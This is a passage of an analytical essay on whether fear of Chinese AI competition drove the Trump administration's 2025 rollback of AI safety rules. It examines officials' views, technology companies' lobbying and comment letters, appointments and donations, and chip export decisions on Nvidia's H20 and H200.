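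What is known about the drafting mostly supports him. Sacks was central to the AI orders and the Action Plan. Krishnan, who also came from venture capital, was "a key architect" of the plan, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. Biographical notes like that one flatter their subjects, but The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* also calls him instrumental in crafting the December order against state AI laws. No comparable account gives Waltz or Rubio a leading part in writing the rules for American developers. So the technology-investor appointees probably decided those rules, while the security hawks' concerns are easier to find in the Action Plan's passages on export controls and dangerous uses of AI.

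The repeal of Biden's order is a partial exception, because Trump had promised it before these appointees held any office. But by the time he repealed the order, technology investors had their own complaints. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who according to Axios was closely involved in the transition and its AI policy, called his talks with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying". He feared that Biden's officials would strangle AI start-ups and keep the technology in the hands of a few big companies under government control. He doesn't mention China in this account.

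Andreessen made a different argument to Sullivan, who told Axios that Andreessen had urged him to think about how much better it would be for the world's AI applications to run "on American rails" than on another country's. Sullivan found this "a very fair point". Andreessen may have believed it as firmly as his complaint about start-ups. He may also have judged that it was more likely to interest a national security adviser.

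Waltz was national security adviser in April 2025, but by July Rubio was acting adviser as well as secretary of state. Vance told Douthat in May that Rubio was also the national archivist and the head of the foreign aid agency. The National Security Council, the White House staff under the adviser, therefore had a part-time head when the Action Plan came out. That probably made it harder for security officials to win an argument with Sacks, whose main subject was AI.

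The government also lost technical expertise. Buchanan told Schneider that Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist, got Vinh Nguyen fired as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Buchanan rated Nguyen among the best civil servants he had worked with, and said some of the people in the intelligence agencies who best understood AI had gone. A government preoccupied with Chinese AI would have had good reason to keep them.

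These staff changes are only weak evidence against the view that fear drove the 2025 retreat. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day, before the changes, so they can't explain that decision. And Rubio, who replaced Waltz, was not friendly to Beijing. The changes matter more for the later measures, because they left security officials less able to question whether lighter rules would help against China.

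### Why the same fear led to different rules

Biden's officials feared China at least as much as Trump's did, but they kept safety requirements and even treated the rivalry as a reason for caution. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, Sullivan said that a world in which the leader in AI wins "a heck of a lot" would call for more computing power, talent and electricity, but would also put "a high premium on safety" and on talks between the United States and China. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argued that neither side should race ahead without discussing the dangers. He cited a joint statement of November 2024 in which Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

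Someone who fears China also has reasons to want the reports that Trump abolished. Officials could use them to check how well companies guarded their models' weights against Chinese spies, and to get some idea of what a Chinese model might soon be able to do. Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that Biden's team had been "building a foundation" for something its successors would have to address as a matter of national security.

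So fear alone did not produce the retreat, but defenders of the race explanation have two replies.

The fear may have grown after Biden left, but the alarm over DeepSeek came too late to explain the repeal of his safety order, and it did not have to lead to deregulation. Sullivan told The Verge that he would have responded to DeepSeek by stressing that the company's chief executive called chips its main constraint, and that the release strengthened the case for export controls. Sacks responded to the same model by praising the end of Biden's order.

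There is also some evidence that Trump's own fear had shrunk. Sullivan told The Wire China that Trump sees China "through an economic lens", wants a deal with Xi, and gives the country a much lower priority in his national security strategy than Biden did. Sullivan is a political opponent whose chip policy Trump partly reversed, so one should discount this somewhat. But Foreign Affairs' *What Does China Want?* (2026) also describes Trump as having helped create a hard line on China in his first term and become much more interested in deals in his second. Trump could want a trade deal and still worry about Chinese AI, and his subordinates could have grown more fearful as he grew less so. Overall, though, there is little support for the idea that fear rose sharply between the two administrations.

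The better explanation is that fear of China worked in combination with officials' beliefs about AI and regulation. A country can stay ahead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down, and Hausenloy expects hawks to lean further toward slowing the rival the more dangerous they think AI is. Biden's officials worried about AI and concentrated on restricting China's access to chips, which left them free to ask American developers for safety reports. Officials who thought the dangers were exaggerated and that rules hold companies back could start from the same fear of China and decide to remove the rules.

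This is a coherent account, and it may well be true of some people. But it has an awkward consequence, which a simple inequality makes easier to see. Suppose an official expects a safety rule to prevent harm worth *b*. The rule delays American companies by *d* months, and every month of lead lost to China does harm worth *L*. Let *r* stand for all the official's other objections to the rule, such as a general dislike of regulation, complaints about political bias or the wishes of donors. The official will want to repeal the rule if

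*d* × *L* + *r* > *b*

Fear of China drives this official only if *r* alone does not exceed *b* and the worry about China changes the outcome. Nobody in the White House worked this out with numbers, but the inequality shows how each belief affects the argument.

Biden's officials had a high *L*, but they kept the reporting duties because they put *b* high and presumably thought *d* was close to zero. Sacks thought the warnings about AI were wrong, which makes *b* small, and he disliked regulation on other grounds, which makes *r* large. Those two beliefs gave him enough reason to repeal the order even if China had been ten years behind. His doubts about AGI also reduce *L*, because a short delay matters less when no country is about to gain a permanent advantage. Since those doubts also help to explain why Trump's officials deregulated, fear of China is less necessary to the explanation.

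Vance is harder to judge than Sacks. He took the dangers of AI more seriously and described defeat by China in much darker terms, so both *b* and *L* were probably larger for him. If fear of China was decisive for anyone in the second administration who spoke about it at length, it was most likely Vance. But his remarks to Douthat were about a pause, for which *d* would be very large, and he did not say that he would have kept Biden's order if China had not been a rival.

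The length of the delay, *d*, should have been the easiest part of the dispute to settle. The delay was probably short, because Biden's order required companies to file reports but not to get permission. Yet Sacks, Krishnan and Vance did not estimate in these statements how much delay the reports caused, and neither did Sullivan. When The Verge suggested to him that Republicans saw lighter regulation as a way to beat China, he replied by arguing for chip controls.

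## What companies said about China and what access they had

Officials argued about AI rules without estimating how long the rules would delay American companies. The companies were better placed to know, and in February 2025 the White House invited public comment on what the AI Action Plan should contain. In its 15-page response, OpenAI (2025) gave figures for several delays: 12 to 18 months for federal approval of an AI product's security, ten years or more for a new power line, and a year or longer for permission to do classified work. It gave no such figure for state AI laws, only the number of bills introduced that year (781) and a warning that they risked "bogging down innovation".

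Most of those bills were only proposals, so any estimate of the delay would have been partly guesswork. But OpenAI asked for relief from state safety rules on the ground that they helped China, without saying how much they helped.

### Warnings about China before 2025

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation years before anyone proposed safety rules for frontier models. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind them. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in a publicity stunt to court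 the Chinese government.

A news photographer took a picture of Zuckerberg's notes for the 2018 hearings. Next to the question "Break up FB?" Zuckerberg had a reminder that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter regulation of large technology companies, quoted the notes in a 2023 analysis.

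The notes are unusual evidence because he did not mean the public to see them. They show that he had the China argument ready as a tool against a particular threat to his company, but not that he disbelieved it. He would probably have written the same notes whether or not he believed it, and they match what he was saying in public.

AI Now collected many later examples. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second in command, said that nobody was going to break up the big Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Former defence officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A year later the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race in opposing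 a federal privacy bill.

AI Now compiled a timeline of events in which people invoked China, to show how an occasional talking point became an established position with its own institutions. For example, when the National Security Commission on AI closed in October 2021, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its director continued to pursue the same goals through the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. The timeline is good evidence that the argument spread, but it doesn't show how often companies fought regulation without mentioning China. AI Now also calls the antitrust version of the argument "cynically promoted", but it gives evidence of the companies' interests and little evidence of what their executives believed.

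The companies' argument did not persuade every government, which is a reason not to overstate their influence. According to the same analysis, President Biden rejected their reasoning in a July 2021 order on competition, which declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Two years later he imposed the reporting duties on AI developers.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, privately warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

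An intelligence official is better placed than most people to judge whether such a project exists. China did publish a national AI plan in 2017, but that is very different from a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Altman may have believed a rumour, since the official was judging how Altman used the claim and could not know what he thought. Altman was also asking for money. The episode therefore damages his credibility on China more than it explains why the government withdrew safety rules eight years later.

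### Studies of who spread the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the most direct study of the companies' role. It traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to ask for military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, covers much of the same history for general readers.

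This kind of tracing provides good evidence of who made the argument and what they wanted, but weaker evidence of motive, because almost every company wants something from Washington and a search for who benefits will nearly always find someone. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, which disagrees with several of the article's other subjects about chip sales. The article nonetheless describes Anthropic's chief executive as a key promoter of the race story.

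Ó hÉigeartaigh has made a stronger claim elsewhere, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that the narrative of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper attributes much of the lobbying to the technology industry. It compares the industry to earlier groups that had inside information and a narrow interest in rivalry, and that exaggerated foreign threats. However, "US-associated actors" includes officials and think tanks as well as companies.

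*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, traces the Cold War framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who regard AI's military uses as vital to national security. It lists commercial interest among the critics' objections. This fits the 2022 chip controls, which Biden's officials imposed against Nvidia's wishes. Companies encouraged the fear of China and often gained from it, but they were not its only source and probably not the main one.

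Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry influence in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes and noted what the speakers took for granted. One theme was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, the head of the start-up Deep Media, warned them against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation.

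Leach argues that senators adopted these ideas from industry witnesses, but the order of the examples makes this doubtful. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said he was concerned about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Leach lists Dally as a witness at the third hearing and Gupta at the fifth. Coons could have heard the idea from lobbyists earlier, but the hearings aren't evidence that he did. Gupta's point also differs from the race argument, since he objected to Chinese rules as a model, not to American rules as a handicap.

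One person did all the coding for the study, did not report how often each theme came up, and gave the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. By the lower count, ten of the 16 came from the technology industry. So companies had more opportunity than anyone else to tell these senators what AI was and what regulating it would cost, whatever the senators already thought about China.

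### Campaigns against state AI laws

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it that September.

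The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already argued, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. Yet he didn't mention China when he complained that Biden's officials would strangle start-ups. A firm that owns shares in AI start-ups has a reason to oppose a testing requirement whether or not China is catching up. Andreessen may well have held both objections sincerely. If so, fear of China was one of several reasons, and he might have opposed regulation without it.

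Meta worked partly through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group it funds. Transformer reports that in 2025 the group ran Facebook and television advertisements saying the United States was in an AI race with China. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Advertisers choose messages they expect to persuade viewers, so the campaign is better evidence of what American Edge thought viewers feared than of what anyone at Meta feared.

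By then, senior members of both parties accepted the premise. Abiri quotes from a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness on 8 May 2025, two weeks before the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, said "America has to beat China in the AI race". Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" in January. He did so, though, in a speech calling for more bipartisan work on AI.

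Companies therefore had to persuade these senators that state laws would slow American companies enough to matter, not that China was a serious rival. The claim about state laws was harder to prove. Altman's wording avoided that claim, so a senator could agree with it and then vote for the moratorium, for a federal safety law or for neither.

The most expensive campaign began after most of the 2025 measures. In August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one to shape AI policy in California and another to support state candidates. This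 spending came too late to have caused the repeal in January, the House vote in May or the Action Plan in July. It could have influenced the December order, or legislators who were thinking about their next election.

### Different requests from the same premise

The comments on the Action Plan allow a fairer comparison than advertisements because the companies answered the same question from the same office within a few days of one another. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments and linked every proposal to it.

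OpenAI's argument about copyright went furthest. It asked the government to protect fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some use of copyrighted work without permission, so that AI companies could go on training models on such work. It argued that Chinese developers would take whatever data they wanted, and that if American companies couldn't do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over". Even if that is right about the data, the government could also have kept American companies competitive by paying publishers for licences, but OpenAI asked for fair use protection, which would cost it nothing.

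OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Companies that joined would be protected from state rules on frontier model security, and OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant this protection. OpenAI argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which gives China an advantage. That is probably true, but it is equally true of American tax, labour and privacy laws, so a government can't use it to decide which rules are worth having.

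Google was less dramatic, beginning its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) by saying that America currently leads the world in AI. In a summary on its blog, Google put investment first and asked for policy reforms to meet AI's growing demand for energy. It took largely the same positions as OpenAI on copyright and state laws, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025).

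In January 2025, Biden's officials published the "diffusion rule", which limited exports of advanced AI chips and some model weights worldwide. Finkle responded for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Releases Statement on Biden Administration’s “AI Diffusion” Rule*, writing that the federal government had wisely refrained from dictating how companies design and sell mainstream computers. He credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for America's success in AI. Nvidia was also campaigning to sell chips to China.

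Anthropic (2025), by contrast, wanted the government to do more. It asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China, and for a lower limit on orders some countries could place without review. The existing limit was 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million. Anthropic also wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, test powerful models for dangerous abilities and help AI companies protect themselves from spies.

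The table compares these positions. The Nvidia row is based on the statement on the diffusion rule, the Meta row on the American Edge campaign, and the other three rows on the March 2025 comments.

| Company | On China and foreign rivals | Main requests | Benefit to its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030, and the US lead is narrowing | Preemption of state frontier-safety rules, fair use, faster permits, federal purchases, continued chip controls on China | Less liability, cheaper data, more computing power, a large customer |
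| Google | America leads the world in AI | Energy reforms, relief on copyright and state laws | More power for data centres, cheaper data, fewer rules |
| Meta, through American Edge | State laws would let China surge ahead | No patchwork of state laws | Fewer rules for its models and products |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | No worldwide limits on chip exports | More customers |
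| Anthropic | China is trying to build powerful AI with military uses, and smugglers supply it with chips | Tighter chip controls, government testing, better security at AI companies, more power, federal purchases | Weaker Chinese competitors, more computing power, a large customer |

The companies agree that America should stay ahead of China but disagree about how. Each company's requests depend on a further belief about what decides the race, such as data, chips, worldwide sales or freedom from state laws, and that belief favours the company's own products. The claim that China might win therefore cannot have been the whole reason for any of these requests, because it equally supports the opposite request from a company in a different business.

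OpenAI and Anthropic also made similar requests where their needs overlapped. They disagreed about state laws and safety testing in 2025, but both asked for faster construction of power supplies and more government purchases of AI. Anthropic proposed 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. Its argument for the new power relied less on China than on authoritarian countries that were offering cheap energy to attract American developers. Anthropic also suggested that the government identify every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work.

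### Whether Anthropic is an exception

Anthropic's conduct is hard to reconcile with the view that companies used fear of China only to escape regulation, because Anthropic used that fear to ask for more regulation. But critics can accuse Anthropic of self-interest too. Transformer counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key player in spreading the idea that America must reach powerful AI first. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it got there first. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while most of the lost sales are Nvidia's.

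Testing requirements might also help Anthropic, because a company that already employs people to look for dangerous behaviour in its models could comply more cheaply than a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic told the White House that R1, a model from its competitor DeepSeek, had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking had an obviously malicious purpose. Three months later, a House committee sent written questions to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In the preamble to one, the committee noted that American models "like Claude", Anthropic's own product, refuse such requests. Clark (2025) replied that DeepSeek had reported training R1's underlying model on Nvidia chips that it probably bought before export controls covered them, a reply that supports the controls Anthropic was asking for.

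Anthropic says the chip controls protect the country. It argued in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that keeping America's lead in computing power is essential to national security and prosperity, because it expected powerful new AI systems in the coming years. In March it had predicted that these systems could arrive as early as late 2026 or 2027. Anyone who believes that forecast has a strong reason to support restricting chips, regardless of who employs them.

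In its March letter, Anthropic also told the government that its newest model had made "concerning" progress in helping with biological weapons, and that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical risks to national security. A company interested only in sales would have had little reason to volunteer either point, although a reputation for candour helps a company that sells itself as the safe choice. The letter is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic was sincere about the dangers of AI. It is weaker evidence that the company was sincere about China, because its stated fear and its commercial interest both favour the same policy on chips.

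### Appointments, holdings and donations

Some companies had close ties to officials in the second Trump administration. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the campaign against SB 1047. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models and sells AI services to the Pentagon. The day after Trump's inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, is an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company.

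Transformer also describes David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Officials often sell shares when they take office, so this doesn't establish what Sacks stood to gain when a particular order came out. The White House gave him ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters in which he has a financial interest. By granting them, the White House acknowledged that he had such interests, but this doesn't show that they changed his advice. Sacks also disliked AI regulation on principle.

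Vance's ties to venture capital are older. He was a principal at an investment firm owned by Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, and Thiel spent $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. These ties help explain how Vance became vice president, but they don't explain his fear of a Chinese victory well, since he described it to Douthat in much darker terms than most investors use.

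These careers could have affected policy in two ways. Former employers might have persuaded the appointees, or Trump might have chosen people who already agreed with those employers, in which case nobody had to convince them by talking about China. The second seems more likely for Krishnan and Sacks, whose opinions fit the industry they came from. It is also harder for researchers to observe because it requires no meetings or memos.

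Outside networks helped to staff the Biden administration too. Transformer, drawing on a report in Wired, traces the chip controls to people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded that centre and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It had also given $30 million to OpenAI, and its own founder and former chief executive later joined Anthropic.

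Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave $1 million each, together about 2.5 per cent of the total, and Altman and Palantir's chief executive each gave the same amount personally. The gifts probably earned the donors goodwill and perhaps invitations, but they cannot have prompted Trump's promise to repeal Biden's AI order, which he made a year before he won the election. The donors also disagreed about chip controls on China, which OpenAI asked the government to keep and Nvidia opposed.

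Companies could also get a hearing without favouring deregulation. Axios (2025) reported that in March 2025 Anthropic's Amodei and Clark were due to meet Trump administration officials and congressional Republicans, including members of the House committee on China, to ask for stronger export controls. Anthropic was taking its warning to the security hawks, the officials and legislators most likely to agree with it.

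### Requests that reappeared in policy

Several of the companies' requests appeared in later decisions. OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic had asked the government to preserve it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and kept much of its testing work, which either company could have claimed as a success. In July, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and it praised the plan's support for faster permits and federal use of AI. OpenAI (2025) was also pleased, and in October it thanked the White House science office for consulting people across the AI field.

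These matches don't prove influence. The White House received 10,068 comments, according to NITRD, the federal office that collected them. If only one in a thousand asked for a particular policy and the government adopted it, about ten people or organisations could say it had taken their advice. Just Security also lists civil liberties advocates, university research centres and a publishers' association among the respondents, and some of them wanted the opposite of what OpenAI wanted.

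In its request for comments, the government also signaled the answers it wanted by asking for priorities that would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering AI innovation. OpenAI opened its letter with a quotation from Trump's January order and then cited Vance's speech in Paris. So when the Action Plan and a company's letter use similar language, the company may have borrowed it from the White House. The letters came almost two months after Trump had revoked Biden's order, so they could only have influenced later decisions.

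The White House evidently did not grant every request that came with a warning about China. OpenAI had told the government that the whole race was at stake over copyright, but the Action Plan made no recommendation on it. OpenAI also asked for preemption of state laws, and the plan offered only limits on some federal funding. Anthropic welcomed the plan but was still asking for strict export controls and for standards that would make AI developers disclose more about their work. The White House was most willing to grant requests that officials already favoured, such as faster building and fewer restrictions.

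If an early draft of the plan lacked the relevant passage, and the passage appeared after a meeting with the company, that would be better evidence that the company's request caused the policy. The career histories, investments and donations in Transformer's article are evidence that companies had the opportunity to influence policy, and they make influence more probable than if the appointees had no such ties. But we can't tell from them what the drafters would have written otherwise.

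### What would show that a company did not believe it

Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that the industry hopes to use fear of China to avoid democratic control. The companies' behaviour is consistent with this, but also with honest alarm, because an executive who really expected China to win would bring it up in every hearing and proposal. OpenAI's 30 or so references to China show that its staff thought the subject would interest the Trump administration, but are little evidence of whether they were worried about China themselves.

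Private statements that contradicted the public ones would be much better evidence of insincerity. If a company told Congress that China was months behind while its own forecasts put the gap at several years, the company's claim would be hard to defend as sincere. An internal message describing China as a useful line for an argument the company didn't believe would be even stronger evidence. Evidence that lobbyists had tested several slogans on voters and found that China worked best would be weaker, since people also test slogans they believe.

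The public record has some evidence of this kind, and it is mixed. The official's remark about Altman's "sales pitch" is the nearest thing to a private contradiction, but it is one listener's opinion from 2017. OpenAI was fairly restrained about DeepSeek's R1 model in its 2025 letter. It wrote that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" and treated the release mainly as a sign that the lead was narrowing. If OpenAI had been willing to say anything to frighten the government, it could have made R1 sound much more powerful.

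An investor loses money by being wrong, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's investments are still weak evidence that he feared losing to China. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in the race with China, and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invested mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Jacobin, the fund had reached $45 billion by the time it collapsed in July 2026. He clearly believed that AI would need a great deal of electricity and hardware, but such shares could rise on American demand alone, so he could have bought them whatever he believed about China.

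## Selling AI chips to China while warning of defeat by China

Anthropic and Nvidia had asked the White House for opposite policies on chips, and over the next two years the Trump administration sided with each at different times. It restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved sales of a chip almost seven times as powerful in December. In November 2026, it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad.

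The safety reports that Trump stopped requiring probably delayed American developers very little, while selling advanced chips to China directly speeds up Chinese developers. An official who removed safety rules to protect every month of the American lead should have worried at least as much about chip sales.

### What the controls measure

Developers train a frontier model by running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. More computing power lets them train larger models, try more experiments and serve more customers. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the officials who wrote the October 2022 export controls assumed that performance equals the quality of the chips times their quantity. The controls limited the processing power of each chip that American companies could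 sell to China and, at first, the speed at which chips could exchange data.

Regulators measure a chip's processing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length makes the scores comparable, because a chip can do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Since October 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the strictest controls have covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips above 1,600 that have enough processing power for their size.

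Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within these rules, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* explains. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for a further tier of controls. The H200 belongs to the same generation of chips, but Nvidia did not weaken it for export.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second on 16-bit numbers | 148 trillion | 989.5 trillion |
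| TPP (the figure above × 16) | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Share of the 4,800 threshold | 49% | 330% |
| Time for 50,000 chips to do 10^26 operations | 391 days | 58 days |

The TPP figures match the rounded ones in MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's research note. The last row assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, which is fairly typical of large training runs. Biden's order had required safety reports for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could do that much training in two months with H200s, but it would need thirteen months with the same number of H20s, and by then its competitors would probably have moved on. It could also finish in two months with about 334,000 H20s, but it would have to buy, power and connect them all.

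*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, puts the H200 at nine times the maximum that the controls permit. That seems to refer to the lower threshold for dense chips (15,832 / 1,600 ≈ 9.9). The H200 is also at 3.3 times the better-known threshold of 4,800.

TPP understates the H20's value for running finished models. When a model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's (4 terabytes a second compared with 4.8). The H20 was therefore worth having even before the H200 was available. The H200 is much better for training new models, though.

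### From the diffusion rule to the H20

In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped Biden's diffusion rule, a set of worldwide limits on AI chip exports, two days before companies had to start complying. Nvidia had attacked the rule in January, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that other companies and allied governments protested too. Anthropic had wanted to tighten the rule.

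The department's reasons resembled the ones Trump's officials gave for removing safety rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, wrote in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and that Biden had offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. The bureau mentioned China only in connection with restrictions. On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models.

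A month earlier, the administration had treated the H20 as a danger and told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. It did this even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club and the press had reported that the chip was safe from restrictions. Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s*. In March, Anthropic had asked for controls on the H20. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had also argued that Chinese buyers were using the chip in supercomputers, which existing rules already prohibited. The government gave Nvidia the same reason for requiring a licence.

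Of the 2025 chip decisions, this restriction is the best evidence that fear of China could outweigh a favoured company's interests. However, Trump was also raising tariffs on China that month, so he may have wanted the restriction to put pressure on the country.

In July the administration announced that it would grant the licences after all. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits Huang, who lobbied Trump in person and argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it went without them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the US wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". He also said that month that the decision was part of a trade deal over rare earth magnets, which China makes and American manufacturers need.

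Security experts and former officials of Trump's first administration protested in a letter to Lutnick, calling the reversal "a strategic misstep that endangers the United States' economic and military edge". These security hawks from Trump's own side were applying the argument about the race with China to chips.

In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 per cent and that the H20 was obsolete. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the deal gave the government an incentive to approve dangerous sales. The deal also raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service (2026) examined whether the government could lawfully charge for export licences.

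### The H200 decision

Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea at the end of October 2025. Afterwards he said they had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not Blackwell, the company's newest generation of chips (Bloomberg, *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell*, 2025). Trump declined to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip made for China.

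On 8 December Trump approved sales of the H200 to China instead. In a social media post he said he had told Xi, who had "responded positively", and that the US would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. He promised security conditions and cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as reasons. The government later arranged to collect its share as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The tariff applies when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

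The Commerce Department put the decision into a regulation in January 2026. Officials would review licence applications case by case and refuse licences for sales to blacklisted buyers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, says the rule capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers, or roughly 890,000 chips. It predicts that sales on this scale would greatly strengthen Chinese frontier AI, and that the Chinese military would get some of the computing power because nobody can reliably control who uses a chip or for what.

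The cap of 890,000 H200s is clearly large compared with the AI computing power China already had. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. That implies a total equivalent to about two million H100s. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the cap would add around 45 per cent. This percentage is uncertain because Epoch's range for the smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

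The White House also helped Nvidia in Congress. In 2025, Republican Senator Jim Banks tried to amend the annual defence bill with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and Congress dropped it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks later put Nvidia's spending at $5 million.

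### China's refusals

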